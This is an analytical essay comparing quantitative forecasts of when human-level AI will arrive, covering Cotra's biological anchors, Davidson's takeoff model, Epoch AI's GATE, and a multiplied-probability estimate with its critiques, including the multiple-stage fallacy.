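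Alexander judged that both forecasters had come close on spending and on the price of computing. This is fair for Cotra's spending forecast up to 2025. In 2020, when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, she expected a billion-dollar run by 2025. The discussion of *Takeoff speeds update* includes an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Cotra was therefore off by a factor of two or three, over a period when spending grew a hundredfold or more. Professional forecasters did worse when the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a 2022 tournament similar questions. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that their answers on spending were much too low.

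Since then, spending has not slowed as Cotra expected. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Both rates are far above 1.4x, though they cover serving customers as well as training, so they don't directly show how the cost of a single run is changing.

The error in the estimate of algorithmic progress was much larger. Over five years, growth of 1.3x a year makes training about four times more efficient, and growth of 3x makes it 243 times more efficient.

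### How one paper on image recognition led to the low figure

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her model.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six programs for recognising objects in photographs, released between 2012 and 2019, and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

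That rate equals about 1.7x a year, well above the one Cotra used. She lowered it because she suspected it overstated progress toward transformative AI. Researchers could work directly on a standard image test, but they couldn't yet measure improvement on a transformative model because none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. So she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. The paper therefore explains only part of the error, and her adjustment explains the rest. She wrote that many readers would want to choose differently, and that some might reasonably adjust in the other direction.

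Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, so researchers had already found most of the savings there, while the hardest problems still left plenty of room for improvement. That may be right, but the choice of task can't be the full explanation. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* analyzed about a hundred programs on the same collection of photographs, using a different statistical method, and found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of computation every nine months, or 2.5x a year. A larger sample of image programs would have taken Cotra most of the way to the later figure.

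For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI finds that the compute requirement halves about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses 4x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running models on standard tests and found that the price of a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because this third estimate measures the cost of running a model, while Cotra's input concerns the cost of training one.

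Other measures give very different rates. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how fast later developers reduce the compute needed to match a result that someone has already achieved. Its author thinks the figure is probably too high, partly because newer models may have trained on material resembling the tests. That rate cannot be the right input for Cotra's model. If algorithms had improved 60-fold every year since 2020, the medium-horizon requirement would have fallen below 10^26 FLOP by 2025, and her billion-dollar run would have supplied ten times the compute required. Crox's most cautious scenario uses a rate of only 1.5×, because some critics think Epoch AI's method fails to distinguish cheaper versions of old models from better new ones.

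### Why the growth rate mattered more than the anchors

Critics argued most about the strange anchors, especially the nematodes. A simplified version of the model shows how much the anchors matter. It uses only the median requirement for each anchor and stops growth abruptly at each ceiling, whereas Cotra's curves flatten gradually, so its dates only approximate hers. The table gives the first year in which someone could afford each requirement, first with her inputs and then with the same inputs except that algorithms improve 3x a year and never reach a ceiling.

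| Anchor | Cotra's inputs | Algorithms at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | by 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2043 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2038 |
| Evolution | 2078 | 2042 |

With Cotra's inputs, the probabilities of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors add up to 35%. The medium-horizon anchor adds another 30%, which takes the total past 50% in 2044. The median is still 2044 if every anchor except the medium-horizon one is removed, because the anchors that require less compute and those that require more had been balancing each other. Astral Codex Ten reports that the full model also barely changes when only the most plausible anchor remains.

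This result holds only because Cotra spread her probabilities on both sides of the middle. Someone certain of the long-horizon anchor would have forecast 2063. In her model, spending and most algorithmic progress reach their ceilings in the early 2040s. After that, affordable computation grows by only about 1.4x a year, so each further order of magnitude takes more than seven years. With faster algorithms, the gap between the medium and long horizons shrinks from nineteen years to five.

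Changing the growth rate shifts the date in every row, and nothing offsets the shift. The date for the evolution anchor, which critics had said required an absurd amount of computation, moves 36 years earlier, to before the medium-horizon anchor's date under the original inputs.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed this weakness early on. He argued that Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a re-run of evolution. The simplified model largely supports him. If the price of computing halves every five years instead of every two and a half, the medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to 2060. In the comparison with the tournament forecasters, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* also traces much of the difference in results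 to this input.

Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that a model can still be useful once a reader grants them. He thought Nostalgebraist had picked the wrong input but was right in general that a model with many parts can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra had very little evidence for her forecast of algorithmic progress, and had complained that she spent her time on the wrong things. Her long discussion of the anchors could have changed a good deal without moving the median much, while the input she researched least moved it by a decade or more.

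With the corrected growth rates, both models give dates close to those forecasters now favour, and Crox's re-run of Davidson's model gives about 2030. Alexander takes this as a good sign for the method, but it is only agreement with other forecasts, many of which come from people who learned to think about the question from Cotra's report.

### Why adjustable inputs did not prevent overconfidence

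Readers could change any of the growth rates in Cotra's spreadsheet. The published probabilities, however, used fixed growth rates and a distribution only for the training compute requirement, which is why the model gave early dates such low odds.

At those rates, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10^28 FLOP. This is enough for the typical lifetime case, to which Cotra gave a 5% weight, and for the low end of the short-horizon distribution. All the other anchors require more. The model could produce an early date only if the compute requirement was very low, not because progress was fast.

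In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who wanted distributions instead of the fixed rates, also reran Cotra's code with different inputs. He expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, though he had two more years of data. In a later update he put his median for human-level AI at 2030 or earlier.

A rough calculation indicates how much his proposal would have changed Cotra's forecast. If she had given a one-in-three chance to algorithms improving 3x a year and a two-in-three chance to her own rates, the fast case would have about a 50% chance of success by 2033 and her original case a little over 10%. Weighted together, they give about 25%, roughly double the original figure, even though the slower rate is still treated as more likely.

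Cotra published an aggressive set of inputs and a conservative one alongside her best guess. A reader can see from them how far the median moves with the inputs, but not how likely each set is, so they don't raise the probability of an early date in the main forecast. Even the aggressive set had a median of 2040, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to that year.

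## Models in which AI speeds up AI research: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the world until someone can afford to train a transformative system. Until then, companies buy computation and improve their algorithms at the same pace however much work existing AI can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps Cotra's approach to estimating the computation required but replaces her fixed growth rates with a simulated economy. In this economy, AI takes over a growing share of the work, including AI research, which speeds up the development of more capable AI.

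He called the simulation the Full Takeoff Model. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to being able to do all of it. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where visitors can enter their own values and see how the results change.

### The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily automate". A cognitive task is anything a person does with the brain or could do remotely, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. The measure weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if firms would profit from using it, could reorganise their work around it within a year, and could run enough copies to replace everyone who does the task now. Firms need not have done any of this yet.

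Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks, worth about $10 trillion a year by Davidson's estimate, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which effective training compute must grow to get from AI that can perform 20% of the tasks to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

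His evidence supports different estimates of the gap's size. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which makes it five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and test scores in people suggests two orders of magnitude or fewer. If simple tasks need only short training examples and the hardest need Cotra's long ones, the gap is more than five.

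Davidson roughly estimates that with growing human investment and no help from AI, effective compute would rise by half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. The full simulation includes more obstacles, which lengthen this to twelve years, but AI's contribution shortens it to five.

If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, a wider gap makes takeoff slower in this model but brings full automation sooner. The wider gap puts the 20% milestone at a lower level of compute, so useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

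### How research turns into better software

The model treats research as a stock that builds up over time, and software improves as the stock grows:

**S = (R ÷ R₀)^r**

S is software efficiency, the number of base-year FLOP that one FLOP is worth today. R is the total research input to AI software so far, and R₀ is its level in the base year. The exponent r is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when R doubles. Davidson set it at 1.25. The full model also includes a penalty for adding many researchers at once, because they get in each other's way.

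If I is the research input per year, the formula implies a growth rate:

**yearly growth of S = r × I ÷ (R₀ × S^(1/r))**

Efficiency appears in the denominator, so progress gets harder as software improves. With r at 1.25, once software is ten times better, the next 1% improvement takes about six times as much research. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, meaning that progress comes from research within the model but slows unless the research effort keeps growing. Hardware follows the same law with a much higher return. Each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles computation per dollar about five times.

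AI enters the formula through I. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much of it done. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, though this helps less if the human half is a bottleneck. For example, a thousand automated programmers are of limited use if one person has to check all their results. Davidson guessed how strong such bottlenecks are and derived that when AI does a share x of the tasks, research output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

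| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective compute needed, in FLOP | Research output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 1.05 to 1.2 |
| 10% | 10^31 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.25 to 2 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 2 to 8 |
| 100% | 10^36 | limited by equipment, not by people |

The last row reflects another of Davidson's assumptions, that some of the work in every field requires machines that neither people nor AI can replace. He guessed that with unlimited AI but no extra equipment, hardware research would go about 100 times faster, while the economy as a whole would grow only about sixfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the computers that run experiments.

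To illustrate one turn of the feedback loop, suppose AI has just become able to do 20% of tasks, the stock of past research is 100 units, and human researchers add 25 units a year.

- Without AI, the stock would grow to 125, and software would improve by 32%, since 1.25^1.25 is 1.32.
- AI multiplies the year's research by 1.56, the middle of the range for 20%. The stock grows to 139 and software improves by 51%.
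- Suppose the budget for the largest training run also grows by 25%, and each dollar buys 26% more computation. Effective compute then grows 2.4-fold.
- That takes AI from 20% to nearly 27% of tasks, and the multiplier rises to about 1.86.
- The following year, human researchers contribute 31 units, which AI turns into 58. Software improves by 55%.

If the multiplier had stayed at 1.56, software would have improved by only 46% in the second year, because the stock of past research had grown. Automation has to keep advancing just to offset the increasing difficulty of research, and in this example it advances slightly faster than that requires. The acceleration in Davidson's simulations comes late. Five years before full automation, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years in the median case. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, about every ten weeks.

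The value of r becomes critical after full automation, because AI then does all the research and better software increases the amount of research in direct proportion. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is above 1, the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating even on a fixed stock of computers, unless experiments become the bottleneck. Davidson therefore expected AI to go from matching people to far surpassing them in less than a year.

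Davidson's estimate of r, which determines how strongly AI accelerates its own development in his model, relied on Cotra's cautious view of algorithms, the input she had researched least. He divided the growth of software by the growth of cumulative research. For software, he used her doubling time of two and a half years, although most of the measurements he had found suggested one to two years. A doubling time half as long would have given an r of 2.5.

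### Why sources disagree on the model's date

The Full Takeoff Model forecasts the first year in which AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. Published accounts give its central estimate for that year as 2040 or 2043, and Davidson's own summary contains both 2043 and 2044.

The 2043 date is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs. In the simulation, 10% of runs reach full automation by 2029 and 80% by 2070, while at least 10% do not reach it this century. The 2044 date comes from a single run that uses Davidson's best guess for every parameter.

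He also reports that the best-guess date moves about five years earlier, to around 2039, if developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. OpenAI had found, for example, that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. The AI Futures Project and Crox both give the date as 2040, probably from a version of the tool that includes this trade-off. Davidson looks far-sighted for including it in 2023, since companies began to rely on extra thinking time the following year.

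Users of the tool can choose conservative, best-guess or aggressive values. These labels describe the speed of takeoff, so an aggressive setting can produce a later date. For example, a narrow gap makes takeoff faster but delays full automation. Davidson's comparison of three levels of difficulty shows the effect on dates more clearly, using his best guesses for everything else.

| FLOP for full automation, with 2020 methods | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Date from Cotra's model | Date from the Full Takeoff Model |
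|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

A million-fold increase in the requirement delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. The feedback loop makes Davidson's delay shorter because, when the requirement is higher, AI that falls well short of full automation has more time to help. In the middle case, Davidson attributes about six years of the change from Cotra's date to help from earlier AI and two to faster growth in spending, while other additions to the model made the date somewhat later.

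He also repeated the Monte Carlo simulation for readers who thought Cotra's requirements were too high. With a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median date was late 2033, and a tenth of the runs reached full automation by 2027.

### An assumption in the code

The user enters the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap between it and the 20% threshold, and the code calculates the thresholds for all other shares of tasks from these two numbers. As a result, assuming that the hardest tasks are harder can lower the thresholds for the easiest ones. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32. The user has to raise the requirement to 10^39 and widen the gap to seven orders of magnitude. The code then spreads out the easy tasks too, so the threshold for automating 5% of tasks falls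 to about a twelfth of its previous level, and investors in the model notice AI's potential two and a half years sooner.

A critic rewrote these lines so that the gap no longer affected the easy tasks, then tested both versions on another case, in which a clever trick is enough to take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, so both thresholds are 10^32. The original code brings full automation forward by a little over a year, and the rewritten code by 3.4 years. Neither version has much evidence behind it, which leaves structural uncertainty, or doubt about the equations themselves.

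A slow takeoff goes with an early date when a user changes only the gap. But if takeoff is slow because firms find AI awkward to use, researchers will probably find it awkward too. AI would then speed up research less, and the date could be later.

### GATE: a model in which investment responds to expected returns

The Full Takeoff Model assumes a path for investment rather than deriving it from investors' incentives. Investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* calls these figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", such as the growth of munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

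Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which investment depends on expected returns. The model has three modules.

The AI development module converts money into effective compute. The money pays for chips, factories, data centres, and research into better hardware and software. The module also covers the choice between using computation to train larger models and using it to run more copies of existing ones.

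The automation module calculates how many tasks AI can do, and how much work it does on each, from the amounts of computation used for training and for running AI. Users can choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce permanently.

The economic module calculates total output from the work of people and AI, together with buildings and machines. Part of the output goes to consumption and the rest to investment. Some of that investment goes to AI and feeds back into the first module.

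An imaginary planner divides the output each year to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, with later consumption counting for less. Such a planner would invest early because even distant benefits can far exceed current investment. Davidson's figure for the value of AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work is $10 trillion a year. If that AI is ten years away and the planner discounts the future at 5% a year, the first year's benefit alone is worth about $6 trillion today. In 2023, Davidson put actual investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year. The planner does not wait for AI to reach 6% of tasks before spending more, but rapid expansion is expensive in the model, and energy supplies and the heat from computers also set limits.

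In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows how much computation full automation will take. Real investors lack this knowledge, and Epoch AI provides two optional additions that make the model more realistic. The first gives investors uncertain beliefs about what a given amount of computation will achieve, which they revise as results come in. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment and slow automation. In the second, the planner ignores some of the benefits that research brings to other people, and so spends too little on it. Users can also change the returns to research, the cost of rapid expansion, the limits of hardware efficiency, the computation needed for full automation, and how easily AI's work can substitute for people's.

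The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median parameters give a date of 2034 for human-level AI. This is nine years before the median of Davidson's simulation, but the models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the planner. GATE also shares a weakness with Davidson's model, because it uses Cotra's method to determine the computation needed for human-level AI.

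Epoch AI offers GATE as a way to explore scenarios, and *GATE* describes several of the model's limits. The model leaves out productivity growth from research outside AI and does not account for a possible shortage of training data. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear as AI takes over old ones. Epoch AI also left competition between companies for later work. The model's investment path is therefore the best one for a society acting as a single investor, and actual companies might spend much more or much less.

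### The Full Takeoff Model with measured growth rates

Crox re-ran the Full Takeoff Model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, about twelvefold a year for effective compute, and a lower requirement for full automation. He judged from METR's tests and interviews with AI researchers that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He put those systems at 10^27 FLOP and kept Davidson's spacing between low and full automation. On these assumptions, full automation requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a five-thousandth of Davidson's figure.

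| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten attributes the revised date of 2030 to the measured growth rates, but these rates alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change depends on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data. An error in this estimate would matter less than in the original model, because a requirement ten times higher delays the date by about one year at twelvefold growth, compared with two and a half years at the original 2.5-fold growth.

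Crox got the figure of 2030 by averaging three scenarios he wrote, so it does not come directly from the model either. In these scenarios, full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. He calculated them in spreadsheets, with growth rates he set by hand and no help from AI until about a year before the end. The earliest scenario required full automation by the end of 2026, which had not happened by the start of December.

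### Did the re-run vindicate the model?

In the model's favour, Epoch AI measured the growth rates for other purposes, so Crox did not choose them to produce a particular date. The Full Takeoff Model also let him use evidence that Cotra's model could not. If AI can already do a small share of research, the model can estimate from that how far away full automation is, without relying on the brain or evolution.

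But nearly any model that divides a gap by a growth rate would have given similar dates with these inputs. The one-line formula at the start of this report has no feedback. With Crox's starting point of 10^27 FLOP in late 2024 and growth of twelvefold a year, it gives early 2033 for Davidson's original requirement and late 2029 for the lowered one. The full simulation gives late 2034 and late 2028. The formula and the simulation differ by less than two years in each case, so the revised forecast depends little on the simulated economy.

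In Crox's central scenario, AI's help with research brings full automation forward by only one or two years, compared with about six in Davidson's original model. When spending and human research already increase effective compute twelvefold a year, AI has little time to contribute before full automation. According to Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, AI self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. The data from 2020 to 2025 could therefore test the growth rates that Davidson shared with Cotra, but could barely test the feedback loop, his main addition.

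The correction also leaves r, the most important number in the loop, undetermined. To match the measured threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, Crox kept r at 1.25, citing research by Epoch AI that supports values in that range, and assumed that research input grows 2.4-fold a year. An r of 2.7 with input growing 1.5-fold a year would match the measurement equally well. With either pair of numbers, the model reproduces the past and gives similar dates while people do most of the research, but the results diverge after AI takes over the research. If computers for experiments are not a limit, a tenfold improvement in software makes further progress about 1.6 times faster with r at 1.25 and more than four times faster with r at 2.7.

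## Multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps: the "under 1% by 2043" estimate

Davidson's simulation had a median date of 2043 for AI that could do every cognitive task. In the year he published it, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) put the chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI) by 2043 at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won several prizes in forecasting tournaments.

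Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were entering a contest run by Open Philanthropy and adopted its definition of AGI: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. This is a much harder target than Davidson's. It includes physical work, and it excludes both a superhuman AI that costs too much to run and a cheap one with serious gaps in its abilities. They expected "stunning advancements" in AI by 2043 and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100.

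They listed ten events they thought had to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. This method uses no growth rates and does not produce a date.

| Area | Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| | They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
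| Hardware | Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| | Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| | Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Society | Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| | AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| | Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
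| | Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| | Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The last five figures account for the possibility that a disaster might do little harm to AI progress. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression over twenty years at about 10%, but the chance that one would delay transformative AGI past 2043 at only 5%. The "delay caused by AI" figure covers the possibility that an expensive superintelligent system warns people to slow down.

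### Why three steps scored below 50%

The lowest probability, 16% for running costs, depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, based partly on how much computation a neural network needs to imitate a single neuron closely. Cotra's central estimate was 10^15. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an AGI that needed far more or far less computation than a brain, but in the typical case, improvements in hardware and software together had to cut costs by a factor of about 100,000. By Cotra's estimate, $25 an hour already bought roughly a brain's worth of computation in 2023.

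The 40% for learning speed reflects the short time available. If researchers found the right algorithms in 2038, they would have about five years to train AGI in nearly every human job. A program can play millions of games of Go in simulation, but for many jobs an AI could get feedback only in the real world, which is slow and costs money. Sanders pointed to self-driving cars, which were taking longer to learn to drive than teenagers do, despite billions of dollars of investment. He also found it hard to imagine an AI becoming an excellent swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once.

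The 46% for chips and electricity assumes that the earlier steps succeed, and it would have been much lower without that assumption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were almost certain that any transformative AGI before 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips, which come from factories that take years and enormous sums to build. They expected a world close to AGI to build these factories far faster than they are built today, but without AGI's help, since the factories would have to exist before AGI could.

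### How a product responds to its factors

The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 0.58. That is, ten steps with a 58% chance each would give nearly the same result. None of the individual figures looks extreme, and most are above 50%, yet the product is tiny. Small changes matter a great deal if they apply to every step:

| Probability of each of ten steps | Probability of all ten |
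|---|---|
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Someone who considers the whole outcome as likely as not has to give the average step about 93%.

Changing one step has a limited effect. Doubling any factor doubles the result, so raising the 16% for running costs to 32% gives 0.8%. Raising it to 50% gives 1.2%, and raising it to 100% gives 2.5%. No other single factor can raise the result as much, because the others are already closer to 100%. If the three least likely steps are all certain, the product is 14%. If all five technical steps are certain, it is 38%, because the five possible derailments still apply.

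Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to enter their own probabilities and predicted that readers would find it hard to get a result above 10%. That is true for anyone reluctant to go above 80% on a typical step. But the difficulty reflects the number of steps as much as it reflects anything about AI.

### When multiplying is valid

For three events A, B and C, the rule is:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)**

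Multiplying the events' probabilities is always correct if each is conditional on the earlier events. Multiplying their unconditional probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a paediatrician who took a 1 in 8,500 chance of one crib death in the Clark family, multiplied it by itself, and got a chance of 1 in 73 million for two. Crib deaths tend to run in families, so a second death is more likely after a first.

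Steps toward a new technology can be linked in a similar way. Suppose AGI requires ten steps, and a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be a hard problem, where each step has a 50% chance, or an easy one, where each has a 90% chance. Each step on its own then has a 70% chance, and multiplying the ten 70% chances together gives 2.8%. The correct answer is the average of the overall chances in the two cases, 0.1% and 35%, which is 17.5%.

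The conditional probabilities account for this sixfold difference. Every success is evidence that the problem is easy. If the first step succeeds, the second has a 76% chance of success. The chance for the next step rises to 88% after five successes and 90% after nine. A forecaster who assigns 70% to every step ignores this evidence.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's post on it. The first problem Yudkowsky lists is the failure to use properly conditional probabilities. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined probability of 1.6%.

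Trump passed the first four stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave about 75%. Passing four stages showed that Trump was stronger than Silver had thought, so each of the last two should have had much better odds than 50%. Silver's low initial estimate may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people.

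Yudkowsky also thought people were too reluctant to use high probabilities. An essay on the Alignment Forum, also called *Multiple stage fallacy*, suggests that the market price corresponded to about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if that happened, about a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Those numbers would have sounded overconfident to many people. Someone who refuses to go that high can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

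Another part of the fallacy is treating a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that they all happen. The probability of the outcome also includes the chance of reaching it without completing every step. If the ten steps have a 0.4% chance of all happening and an independent second route has a 5% chance of succeeding, the total is about 5.4%, nearly all of it from the omitted route.

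Listing more routes raises an estimate, just as listing more steps lowers it. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. But if the same obstacle would block all of them, the true figure could be as low as 5%. A forecaster who ignores this correlation can make the probability too high by listing many routes, just as ignoring correlation between steps makes a long list of them too pessimistic.

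None of this shows that breaking a forecast into steps makes it worse. One defender of the method points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of potential customers who get through each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. But nobody can measure how often civilisations invent AGI the way businesses can measure those shares.

### Did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders commit it?

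They had anticipated this criticism and conceded that a method with ten factors was "almost fated to produce low odds". But they said that they had used conditional probabilities and described the steps broadly enough to cover different routes. They did some of this conditioning in their estimate for chips.

They seem to have taken too little account of the earlier steps when estimating the risk from wars. Much of their concern was about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company made nearly all the most advanced AI chips. A critic objected that Taiwan would probably matter less if chip production had already grown massively, as the fifth step requires. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on the current locations of factories.

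The same critic noticed that the list included disasters that could delay AGI but no events that could speed it up. He suggested adding an international race, a costly early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 when it otherwise wouldn't arrive by then, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%. Even at 1% each, the total is over 3%. The 5% figures are made up, and progress would have to speed up a great deal to overcome a delay of decades. But Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

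A deeper objection is that progress on one step can make up for a shortfall on another. Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, and cheaper chips for worse algorithms. The estimate excludes such cases because it requires each step to pass its own test. One critic compared this to adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below average. The total has a 50% chance of being above average, but all five numbers are above average only about 3% of the time.

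Sanders answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. This doesn't answer the objection, because the 3% is also a correct product of conditional probabilities, but for a narrower event than the one in question. The critic withdrew part of the complaint because the estimate for running costs considers hardware and software together. He still couldn't tell what the separate 60% for algorithms measured if a later step covered the cost of computation.

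Critics also disputed the brain estimate. They argued that driving seems to use at least 1% of the brain, which would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per second by the paper's figures, but self-driving cars use only about 10^14. Sanders replied that his range for AGI was wide enough to allow for a similar surprise, and that the cars of 2023 were still far worse than people at unfamiliar roads and rare events. He estimated that lowering the brain figure by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%, which would raise the final result to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

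Some of the disagreement was only about which kind of AI to forecast. One reader thought the contest was really about AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity, which could be expensive and would not need robots. Without the steps requiring low cost and robots, the product is 4%, and without the growth in chips as well, it is 9%. Another reader suggested that an AGI could hire people to do its physical work. Sanders thought it would be silly to say that AI had automated all work if the chief executive was a machine but everyone else still had to go to the office.

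### The ten steps since 2023

Running costs have changed the most. *The Price of Progress* measured a yearly fall of 5x to 10x, and at that rate costs would drop by five orders of magnitude in five to seven years. At 3x a year, the part due to better algorithms, the same drop would take about ten and a half years and still finish well before 2043. The 16% therefore looks much too low if these trends continue and carry over to human-level work. They may not carry over fully, because the price of matching an old result can fall sharply while the newest systems use more computation for each answer.

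The fifth step requires enough chips and electricity for AI to do most of the world's work. The rapid growth in Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing makes this step more likely, but two companies can expand partly by taking a larger share of the available supply.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think likely, the 60% probability for algorithms was too low, and the new systems could speed up several later steps. But that is still a forecast, and it concerns work done on computers. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but Sanders had expected a gradual, city-by-city rollout and said in 2023 that it would not change his view. A car that could quickly learn the roads and rules of any country would have changed it considerably. It is therefore still unclear how quickly AI could learn jobs that depend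 on slow feedback from the physical world, and progress in chatbots is little evidence of whether robots will become cheap.

Three years without a derailment are weak evidence about whether one will occur in the next seventeen. Regulation is especially hard to score, and Lifland and colleagues do not account for it in their forecast dates.

If a reader raises algorithms to 90%, learning and running costs to 80% each, and chips to 70%, but leaves the other six figures alone, the product is 9%, more than twenty times the original. The main limit is now the figures for robots and the five derailments, which together would keep the result to 23% even if everything else were certain. But leaving the derailment figures alone repeats the mistake that critics complained of. Sanders had explained that those figures were so low partly because he expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come so near the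 deadline that a delay of a few years would be enough to miss it. If the technical steps are likely to finish early, most wars and depressions would not delay AGI past 2043. With a 70% chance of avoiding all five derailments instead of 38%, the same reader gets 17%.

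## The AI 2027 timelines forecast and the dispute over its growth curve

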